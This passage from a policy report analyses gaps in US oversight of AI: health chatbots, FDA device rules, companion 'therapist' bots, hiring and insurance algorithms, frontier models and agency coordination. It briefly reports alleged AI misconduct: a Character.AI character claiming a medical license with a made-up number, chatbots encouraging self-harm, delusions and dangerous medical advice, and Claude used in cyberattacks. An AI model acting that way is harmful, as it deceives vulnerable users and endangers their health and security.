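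At the July launch OpenAI also promised not to train its models on connected records or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's training setting. In its November 19 notice, OpenAI still promises not to train on the synced records, but it may now use conversations that refer to them to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. It therefore can't train on the patient's cholesterol result in the synced file, but it may be able to train on a conversation in which the patient asks about that result. The advertising promise also became narrower, since the July version covered those conversations and the November version mentions only the synced data.

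Geoghegan had warned in January that the company could change its terms at any time. The FTC has long taken the position that a company may break Section 5 if it applies weaker privacy terms to data it already holds without its customers' consent, and in February 2024 it warned AI companies against doing this quietly. OpenAI's notice has no separate rule for conversations that took place under the July promise. If the company trained on those without asking, the FTC would have a reasonable deception or unfairness case. Its case over conversations after November 19 would be much weaker, because OpenAI disclosed the change and users can switch training off.

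A Washington State resident is better placed because training future models probably needs consent under the My Health My Data Act, since it is hard to describe as necessary for explaining a cholesterol test. OpenAI could argue that the training setting records the user's consent, but this is doubtful for anyone who never touched the setting, because the act requires a clear affirmative step.

The four questions have two sets of answers for this product, depending on the kind of privacy harm. If OpenAI shared records without permission or lost them to a hacker, the FTC would have authority under the breach rule and could seek penalties. It is also the only federal agency with that job, so it would be accountable if it did nothing. It is unclear whether the FTC would act, because the product is new and the agency has not used the breach rule in any of its three health privacy cases since May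 2023.

The FTC has no rule against data uses that OpenAI's terms allow and the company has disclosed, such as training on conversations. This is a gap in the FTC's powers, and state laws close it only for some people.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Bad medical advice would be a problem even if OpenAI kept every record secret. The FDA's power to act against it depends on whether the software is a *medical device*, which federal law defines largely by intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The same sensor can therefore be a medical device when one company advertises it for diagnosing disease, but not when another advertises it for tracking fitness.

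The FDA judges a product's intended use from its advertising and labels and, according to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also from its user interface and what it does, so the maker's stated intent does not settle the question. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." The same announcement offered help with understanding test results and described how doctors had shaped the model's judgments about how urgently someone should see a clinician. Both the disclaimer and these functions are evidence of intended use.

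The 21st Century Cures Act took two relevant kinds of software out of the device definition. The first is software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle that has nothing to do with disease. The second is decision support for health care professionals, which must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from medical sensors and tests.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
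- It supports or gives recommendations to a professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition, however good its advice is. The FDA wrote in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. It issued the guidance on January 6 and kept this position in a slightly corrected version on January 29.

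Read literally, that sentence covers much of what general-purpose chatbots do every day. But when Marty Makary announced the two guidances as FDA commissioner, he told Fox Business that software that simply provides information could do so without FDA regulation. The two statements are compatible only if information can be separated from recommendations, and a chatbot can give both in a single answer. For example, it might explain what high cholesterol is and then suggest asking a doctor about statins.

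### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The larger changes concerned wearable devices and tools for doctors. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, arguing that estimating blood pressure is inherently a medical use. Under the new wellness policy, a noninvasive wearable may report blood pressure or blood glucose if the maker presents the numbers only as wellness information and has validated any that resemble clinical values. The device may also suggest seeing a professional when a reading is out of range, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

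In 2022, the FDA said that software for doctors was a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This can apply to a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack for a doctor to consider, but not to one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, because the doctor has less time to question the prediction.

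Lawyers who advise device companies disagree about how much this changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift." Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) takes a similar view, though the firm expects the added flexibility to help makers of AI chatbots. By contrast, McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, conclude that the FDA "greatly expanded" the range of products that can count as wellness products without asking for public comment, and they question whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety.

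Much of the disagreement comes from what each side is measuring. Lawyers who compare legal tests find continuity because the four statutory conditions and the FDA's definition of a wellness product have not changed, while those who count the products that can now launch without review find a large change, especially in wearables. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that for single recommendations, the FDA chose not to enforce the law rather than reinterpreting it. The agency can reverse that choice later.

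Neither reading gives much protection to a chatbot that talks to patients. The new leniency on single recommendations covers tools for professionals, so Honigman's prediction fits a chatbot for doctors far better than ChatGPT. The wellness policy doesn't clearly help either, because it excludes products whose functions include treatment guidance meant to direct medical care. In practice, consumer chatbots are protected because the FDA has not tried to regulate them.

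### Who answers for bad medical advice

Some evidence suggests that the risk exists even when a model has accurate medical knowledge. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* trial by Bean and colleagues, about 1,300 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group without them. The models dated from 2024 and today's are much stronger, but some of the failures occurred because people left out important details or misread the answers, which a better model only partly fixes.

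If the FDA's sentence about patient software is right, the agency has authority over many of these chatbots and can use strong tools, including reviewing them before sale and asking a court to stop sales. In that case, the FDA has left an attention gap. If a disclaimer and a general-purpose design are enough to keep a chatbot from being a device, there is a scope gap. No court has decided between these readings for a general-purpose chatbot, and the FDA's public statements support both.

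Congress doesn't seem to have deliberately left this harm unaddressed. When it exempted some decision-support software in 2016, it limited the exemption to software for professionals, which suggests it wanted the FDA to keep overseeing software that advises patients. It had no reason to anticipate a chatbot that, according to OpenAI in July, more than 300 million people ask about their health every week.

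The FDA has decent reasons to be cautious about regulating health chatbots. Its reviews suit products with a fixed purpose, but a chatbot answers questions on any subject, and its maker may replace the underlying model several times a year. Many people who ask chatbots health questions can't easily see a doctor, so blocking the answers would hurt some of them. Search engines and medical encyclopedias also tell people about diseases without FDA review, though the comparison is weaker for a product that reads someone's own lab results and remembers their medications, because its answers are about that person.

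The FTC can help only in limited cases. It can act against a company that makes false claims about its product, as it did with DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. A company that tells users its chatbot makes mistakes and does not replace a doctor has not made that kind of false claim. When the FTC cannot act, an injured person has to sue. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records* (2026) includes a video report on a man suing over what he alleges was bad medical advice from ChatGPT.

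### Companion chatbots that people use as therapists

A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or role-play. On Character.AI, one of the largest services, users talk with characters made by other users, and some of those characters present themselves as therapists. The company describes its characters as fiction, but a depressed person may still confide in one every night.

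The FDA's wellness policy gives these products a lot of room to avoid regulation as medical devices, and the agency says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices. Claims to relieve stress or boost self-esteem count as wellness claims, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder is medical. A product is not low-risk if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. One could stretch the last criterion to cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but the FDA wrote these criteria with physical hazards in mind.

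The need for FDA authorization gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. Woebot, a therapy chatbot with a research record, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder said this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of getting authorized. A companion app that doesn't claim to treat anyone can have the same conversations with the same depressed people without seeking authorization.

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about therapy chatbots that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorized any at the time. The panel discussed a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with depression, then versions sold without a prescription and versions for children. The panel only gives advice, and its discussion concerned products whose makers openly seek to treat an illness, which excludes Character.AI.

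In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' attention, how they approve characters and what they do with the contents of conversations. The orders were for a study under Section 6(b) and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet. This is not surprising, since its last comparable study of social media companies took almost four years from orders to report, but children are using the products in the meantime.

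### The states step in

State officials have gone further than either federal agency. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, under state consumer protection and data privacy laws. It alleged that the company marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment and exposed children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves.

Pennsylvania relied on medical licensing instead. Its medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 for the unlicensed practice of medicine. According to the state, a character presenting itself as a psychiatrist told an investigator that it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a made-up license number. The company usually responds to such complaints by saying that every chat carries a notice that the character is not a real person.

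The Pennsylvania theory is a clever use of an old law, and a false license number is clearly deceptive. But the theory is narrow because licensing laws protect patients from people who pretend to be doctors. A character that gave the same advice while posing as a sympathetic friend would probably be outside the board's authority. A court will also have to decide whether a company practices medicine when its software invents a credential without being told to.

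On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The suits treat bad advice as a consumer protection problem, which avoids the question of whether ChatGPT is a medical device. The states will have to prove what OpenAI told the public about safety, or that its conduct was unfair under their laws.

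Some states have also passed laws specifically about chatbots and mental health. They take two approaches.

| State | What the law requires | Does it depend on offering or claiming therapy? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may assist them but not treat patients | Yes |
| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as able to provide mental health care | Yes |
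| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their makers may not sell users' health information | Mostly |
| New York | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking | No |
| California | The same, with extra protections for minors and a right for injured users to sue | No |

The Illinois and Nevada laws are stricter, with fines of up to $10,000 and $15,000 per violation respectively, but a company can avoid them by not calling its product therapy. They may push vulnerable people from chatbots marketed as therapy toward companion chatbots that aren't. California and New York require less of companies, but their rules depend on how people use the product, which fits the harm better.

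It is unclear which federal agency is responsible for harmful advice from companion chatbots. The FDA could argue that some of these products are devices in practice, and the FTC could argue that they are deceptive or unfair. This leaves an assignment gap, because each agency can reasonably regard the other as better placed to act, and neither has to explain itself if nothing happens. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America sent a complaint about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's services to the FTC and to attorneys general and licensing boards across the country. Sending it to so many offices made sense because none of them was clearly responsible.

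In states that have sued or passed a law, an official is now at least partly responsible for dealing with the harm. Illinois's licensing department is responsible for enforcing the state's ban on AI therapy, and an attorney general who has filed a suit has to answer for how it goes. Most of this enforcement happens after somebody is hurt. A suit can take years, and the states can't review a model before its release the way the FDA reviews a medical device.

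### Where privacy and safety pull apart

Companion chatbots also raise privacy problems, and these are worse than a fitness app's because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. The user is usually the only source of the information, so the Health Breach Notification Rule probably doesn't cover most of these conversations, leaving Section 5 of the FTC Act and state law.

| Product | Privacy harm | Harm of bad advice |
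|---|---|---|
| Chatbot connected to medical records | FTC owns unauthorized sharing, at least on paper; powers gap for uses the terms allow | Same as for a general chatbot, with a stronger argument that it is a device |
| General chatbot answering medical questions | Powers gap in most states | Attention gap or scope gap, depending on intended use |
| Companion chatbot used as a therapist | Powers gap in most states | Federal assignment gap; some states have taken responsibility |

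Protecting users' safety can make it harder to protect their privacy, and vice versa. To notice that a user is suicidal, a company has to scan private conversations, and it may want people to read some of them. OpenAI's notice already allows its vendors to handle health data for safety monitoring. New York's and California's laws effectively require companion companies to do some of this scanning, while a privacy regulator would normally want them to keep and look at less data. An attorney general suing over a suicide will ask for the conversation logs, which a company may have promptly deleted to protect its users.

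Hospitals face the same conflict between privacy and safety. HIPAA lets clinicians disclose information when they believe in good faith that it is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety. HHS could write that exception because it was responsible for the whole rule. For chatbots, the FTC handles privacy promises and the FDA handles medical safety, but neither is responsible for deciding how much of a user's conversations a company should read to keep that user alive.

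## Does the health app record support a claim about AI in general?

Health and companion chatbots leave gaps much like those around health apps. A broader argument uses the health app record against overseeing AI industry by industry at all:

1. Sector laws assign duties by type of firm or product, and AI suppliers often fit neither.
2. Harms outside those types fall to a default enforcer that acts late and with narrow tools.
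3. General-purpose AI produces such harms in more sectors than health apps did.
4. Nobody can repair some of those harms afterwards.

If all four premises hold, oversight by sector alone leaves no regulator responsible for some serious harms. This is a modest claim, because it could be true even if sector regulators dealt well with most AI harms and missed only a few.

### Laws that attach to conduct

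HIPAA fits the first premise well, but many other laws apply to an activity regardless of who supplied the tools for it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that prefers existing laws to new AI rules, notes that federal regulators took the position in 2022 that this duty applies even when a complex algorithm made the decision. ICLE regards the requirement as a burden on lenders. It also shows how an old law can cover a new technology, because a bank can't escape it by buying its model from a software company.

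This objection holds for AI that a regulated business uses on its own customers or applicants. But a law about conduct usually binds the business that makes the decision, while the supplier, which knows the most about how the tool works, may have no duty at all. Such laws also tend to miss products that people use directly, as when a tenant asks a chatbot how to answer an eviction notice. The premise is therefore true of many suppliers and much direct use, but false of a large part of the AI that businesses use.

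### What seven FTC cases can show

The second premise describes the FTC's record on health apps fairly. Still, the FTC acted without waiting the years it would have taken to create a new agency. By 2024 it had tightened its orders and extended the breach rule to most health apps, while Congress had passed no broader health privacy law.

That is a reasonable defense of the FTC's work on the companies it pursued. It is a weaker defense of the FTC's work overall, because most of the telehealth companies that reporters caught sending data to technology firms have faced no FTC case.

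A harder problem for the argument is that people study health apps because the law fit them badly, while new products that old laws covered without trouble get little attention. For example, robo-advisers, programs that choose investments for customers, came under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 because it covers firms that give investment advice for pay. One field where the law fit badly shows that such failures happen, but it is very weak evidence of how common they are.

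The health cases were also unusually easy to detect, because outsiders could record much of what a browser or phone sent out. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, and a patient sees only the denial letter. An agency that depends on outsiders to find problems will probably act even later on harms from such decisions than it did on health apps.

### More sectors, and harms that are harder to repair

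Wider use of AI can also bring it under more regulators, some of which control it tightly. ICLE's examples include the federal rules that require pilots to hold a medical certificate, which make no sense for software. General Motors' self-driving car also had a regulator. In January 2018 GM asked that regulator to exempt the car from safety standards. The regulator took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and GM withdrew the request in 2020 without a decision.

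Those products resemble things the law already covers. A general chatbot can resemble a doctor, a lawyer and a financial adviser within one conversation, and the licensing laws for those professions were mostly written for human practitioners. A chatbot can therefore fall outside the laws of several sectors, rather than just one as health apps did, so the third premise is probably true. It is much less clear how many of the resulting harms are serious.

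The health app record gives only modest support to the fourth premise. Nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again, but money is a tolerable remedy for many other harms, even when it comes late. A court can order back pay for a worker or a refund for a customer, and the prospect of paying may deter other companies.

There are stronger examples in AI itself. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. An FTC order to delete the model would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. A misused model could also contribute to deaths. To prevent such harms, an agency needs powers it can use before a product's release, such as the power to require testing, and the FTC has no such powers.

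Some of the differences between health apps and AI strengthen the argument and others weaken it.

| Difference | Health apps | AI products | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | The app's maker | Often a user or a business customer | Strengthens it, because the supplier can blame someone else |
| What outsiders can see | Data leaving a browser or phone | Usually only the result | Strengthens it |
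| Sector law that applies | Little | A lot, when a bank, employer or insurer uses the AI | Weakens it |
| Companies to watch | Makers of some 350,000 apps | A few frontier developers, and many firms that build on their models | Weakens it for frontier models, since one agency could watch every developer |

### Résumé screening: *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organizations, and some of its features compare applicants with job postings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

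The federal laws Mobley invoked bind employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, much as a health app might argue that it is not a hospital. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She agreed that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, which finds candidates for employers. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their own task of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interviews.

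At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. So unless the vendor were liable as an agent, nobody would be liable. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address," and saw no need to wait for Congress to fix it.

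On her reading, statutes that Congress passed between 1964 and 1990 cover an AI supplier without amendment, which is good evidence against the first premise. But this is one trial judge's ruling on what Mobley alleged, and proving the allegations is harder. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court on November 10 to break up that group, arguing that no evidence shows its AI scored most of them. Workday added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age because the data contained no ages. It also said applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

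The judge will hear these arguments on March 9, 2027. Even if Workday is right, the dispute shows how hard it is for applicants to learn whether software evaluated them. Experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) suggested that this difficulty may be one reason so few people have sued over such tools.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, could help because it can make employers provide information early in an investigation. It backed Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But bias in AI screening usually takes the form of *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking requirement shuts out one group more than others without being necessary for the job. In April 2025,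 President Trump directed all agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). That September, the EEOC told its offices in an internal memo to close every complaint that rested only on disparate impact, according to an Associated Press report in Carrier Management (2025). The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has also eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists who would work on such cases.

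The administration objects that disparate impact law pushes employers to hire by race so that their numbers look balanced. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject are unconstitutional for this reason. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer can keep any requirement the job really calls for if no less discriminatory alternative exists. Burrows chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025.

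The EEOC has left an attention gap, whoever is right about the policy. The Justice Department's opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Congress did not choose the gap, since it reaffirmed disparate impact law by large majorities in 1991. If the Supreme Court adopted the Justice Department's view, the attention gap could become a scope gap.

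This gap does not come from dividing oversight by sector, because the EEOC has also stopped investigating disparate impact from ordinary screening methods, such as a trucking company's test that screened out women who could do the job. The agency settled that case on the women's behalf in 2021.

### Insurers' automated claim denials

Responsibility is easier to assign when an insurer's software denies a claim, because the insurer is regulated and must follow the same rules whether a clerk or a program handles the claim. The best-known dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays to cover its members. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long patients will need care after they leave the hospital.

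The families allege that the tool overrode doctors and led UnitedHealth to stop paying for nursing care too soon, and that the company disciplined or fired employees who departed from the tool's forecasts. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* quotes the company's reply that only medical directors make coverage decisions. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that the court dismissed several claims in February 2025 but kept those alleging that UnitedHealth breached its contract and acted in bad faith under it. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, which the families will need to show how far the tool determined coverage decisions.

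The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a part of HHS, oversees these plans. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes federal guidance on insurers' AI as sparse but says CMS has set some limits on using AI to decide whether to approve treatment in advance. CMS (2025) declined to finalize a proposal for further guardrails. According to Patil and Graham's *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, the proposal would have barred plans from discriminating against members when using AI for these decisions. CMS still has authority over the plans and can penalize them, so any failure here is weak enforcement, for which CMS is plainly to blame.

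State insurance departments can't regulate plans in which the employer pays the claims itself, because ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, shields those plans from most state insurance laws. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*, about 156 million people are in employer plans that state laws don't reach. That figure is too high, because states do regulate the policies that some employers buy from insurers. Still, self-insured plans cover about two-thirds of workers with employer coverage.

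ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, and the Labor Department enforces that requirement. But a patient who wins in court generally gets only the benefit the plan should have paid, with no compensation for any harm the delay caused to their health, and the department generally can't fine a plan for a wrongful denial. This powers gap can make a harm irreparable if the patient dies waiting. The gap is decades older than the software, but AI may make it worse by letting insurers deny more claims at less cost.

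Meanwhile, states have gone ahead with regulating AI in the health plans under their authority. A Georgia law that takes effect in January 2027 bans coverage decisions based solely on AI and requires a licensed provider to approve denials, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. In KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz said that most of the state bills he had seen require a human to sign off on what the AI proposes. That sign-off may involve little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using an automated system, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied.

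### A frontier model that can hack

Suppose a developer releases a model that can find and exploit flaws in computer networks, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The Justice Department can prosecute the criminal under a 1986 law against computer fraud. HHS can penalize the hospital if its security was poor. No federal statute directs an agency to make the developer test the model or add safeguards before releasing it. The FTC could act on false safety claims, but its withdrawal of the Rytr order suggests it would be reluctant to hold the maker of a tool liable for what users do with it.

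This is a scope gap at the federal level, and it fits the argument better than Workday or the insurers do because the supplier belongs to no regulated industry and some of the damage would be permanent. But it is also the least like the health app cases, in which the company itself broke its promises.

Autonomous cyber offense is no longer a speculative risk, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) lists it among risks that it calls "still hypothetical." In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work and people making a few key decisions. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring its own service, and outsiders would have had little chance of tracing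 the attacks to Claude. A regulator could not simply ban the abilities involved, because they also help defenders find and fix flaws.

A 2025 California law gives the state some oversight of the largest frontier developers by requiring them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state regulation of frontier AI development, create no new federal body to write AI rules, and rely on existing sector regulators and industry standards. The NYU center objects that no sector regulator would oversee general-purpose models, so safeguards would depend on standards that companies could abandon.

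The center also calls the White House's silence on this point "a policy choice." Congress knows about the risk and has bills before it but has not voted to leave frontier models alone, so it has not yet made that choice. If Congress enacted the White House plan as written, that would meet all three conditions for a deliberate decision, and calling the result a gap would then be misleading.

### The case for relying on existing law

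ICLE argued the opposite to the White House science office in 2025, saying that AI is too varied for one set of rules because the same broad technology inspects factory parts and evaluates loan applications. It said that rules written early are likely to ban useful products and miss real harms. It also said that existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, enforced by the FTC, EEOC and FDA, already address most AI harms. In ICLE's view, regulators who wait can write better rules once they have seen what goes wrong.

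The Workday ruling and the duties of insurers support much of ICLE's argument. Its claim about enforcement is weaker, because by the end of September 2025 the EEOC had told its offices to drop the complaints most relevant to AI hiring tools. ICLE also claims only that existing law addresses *most* AI harms, which is compatible with the argument from health apps. The two sides disagree about how bad the remaining harms could be and about the consequences of waiting.

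Waiting does little harm if someone can repair the damage in the meantime, as they often can in hiring, but it can do much more if a developer has published a dangerous model's weights. ICLE also wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train models, while keeping states' general consumer protection laws. Much of the existing protection in résumé screening and insurance would survive, but the proposal would probably remove the rules on hacking risks that now bind developers directly.

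ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing passenger safety rules until the industry had more experience. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, now to 2028. Like the interim breach rule for health apps, it was meant to be temporary but has lasted for many years. The FAA kept its power to license launches and protect people on the ground. Applied to frontier models, this precedent would support letting informed users take risks while the government requires licenses to protect everyone else.

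## Coordination among existing agencies

The least disruptive remedy for the gaps described so far is to keep the existing agencies and have them work together. The law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that this is often better than merging agencies, because a merger can lose expertise and may only move the conflicts inside one organization. The tools for coordination range from conversations between officials to councils set up by Congress, and they differ mainly in how strongly they bind an agency that would rather act differently.

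### Shared information and memoranda

Officials often coordinate without a formal arrangement. Freeman and Rossi mention a group of career officials from several departments who met over lunch for 25 years to trade information and work out common approaches. Such contacts require almost no resources, but outsiders can't see them, and they may lapse when the participants leave.

A memorandum of understanding puts this kind of arrangement in writing, though courts generally won't enforce it. In 2005 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission signed one with the CFTC so that it could request data on futures trading. The memorandum did not settle which agency could punish a trader for manipulating gas prices through futures. The two agencies later fought over that question in the court case described earlier, and the energy commission lost its $30 million fine.

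Other memoranda divide up the work. In 1954 the FDA and the FTC agreed that only one of them would bring a case against a given company over prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest required otherwise. That agreement prevents duplicate cases, but it doesn't ensure that either agency acts. To close a gap in responsibility for companion chatbots, a memorandum between the two would need to name the agency that must investigate when a "therapist" character harms someone.

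### Joint letters and joint statements

On July 20, 2023, the FTC and HHS sent a joint letter about online trackers to roughly 130 hospital systems and telehealth companies. Nextgov's *FTC, HHS warn of potential privacy and security risks* (2023) reported that the agencies named Meta Pixel and Google Analytics as examples. According to Manatt's *FTC and HHS Send Letter Warning of Risks From Online Tracking Technologies*, they cited HIPAA, the FTC Act and the Health Breach Notification Rule. After the letter, a telehealth company could no longer use uncertainty about which agency regulated it as an excuse.

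The letter gave neither agency new power, and Hims allegedly kept sharing data for another ten months. In June 2024, the Texas court canceled the part of HHS's tracking bulletin that covered visits to hospitals' public web pages. The FTC couldn't take over, because Section 5 generally doesn't reach nonprofits or governments, which run most American hospitals, and the breach rule excludes HIPAA covered entities. Someone who looks up dialysis on a nonprofit hospital's public page therefore falls into a federal scope gap, however well the two agencies cooperate.

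Joint statements depend even more on who runs the agencies. In April 2023 the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC declared that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to everything else. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues noted in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that it created no obligations and was not enforceable. According to JD Supra, nine agencies, including HHS, had signed a version of it by April 2024.

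Little of this survives in practice. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) found that the EEOC's AI page, which had carried the joint statements, no longer existed in March 2026. On August 7, 2026, the FTC voted 2-0 to stop bringing disparate impact claims in any context. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that Section 5 does not ban discrimination and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans only intentional discrimination. The commission also announced changes to the requirements of three earlier settlements, including one with the car dealer Passport Auto Group. The 2023 statement had linked to the commissioners' reasoning in that case.

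The other signatories made similar changes. According to Mondaq, the CFPB changed its lending rule on disparate impact, effective July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* reported that the attorney general had told Justice Department lawyers to use disparate impact theory more narrowly.

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* quotes two FTC chairs who disagree about the law. Lina Khan said in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted disparate impact claims under the credit act, while Andrew Ferguson says the commission never had authority to bring them. If Ferguson is right, the FTC claimed a power in the 2023 statement that it didn't have. Even if Khan is right, the statement didn't require later chairs to use that power. A future commission could reverse the new policy just as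 easily because it is not a formal rule, as Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* points out.

Having four agencies also provided less protection than one might expect, because they did not fail independently. All four followed the president's April 2025 order on disparate impact. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can even more easily make the FTC follow such an order.

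### Duties to consult

Congress can require agencies to consult each other. Freeman and Rossi rank these duties by how much they burden the agency that wants to act:

| What Congress provides | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission to consult | The EPA "may consult" any federal agency before it registers a pesticide |
| A duty to consult | An agency planning a major project must consult the wildlife agencies about endangered species |
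| A duty to answer in public | The EPA must publish timely comments from the agriculture and health secretaries on its pesticide rules, with its response |
| A duty to follow advice unless the law prevents it | The energy commission can reject other agencies' advice on a hydropower license only if the advice conflicts with its legal duties, and it must publish findings |
| A veto | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement before it issues rules on coal mining waste |

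Consultation between agencies can come too late to affect a decision. Before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the agency that approved offshore drilling had apparently already made its decisions when government ocean scientists raised environmental concerns.

Most of these duties begin only when an agency decides to act, which is a bigger problem for unowned harms. If the FDA never opens a proceeding on general-purpose chatbots, it has nothing to consult anyone about. The Toxic Substances Control Act provides a better model. It has a committee drawn from several agencies that recommends chemicals for the EPA's attention, and the EPA must either act or publish its reasons for not acting. Congress could set up a similar committee to refer AI harms to the FDA or the FTC. The agency could still refuse, but it would have to publicly explain why, which would make an attention gap harder to hide.

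### Joint rules

Two agencies can also write a rule together. Joint rules bind companies, and undoing one normally takes another rulemaking or an act of Congress. They are uncommon, making up 139 of 3,572 federal rules in 2010, or about 4%.

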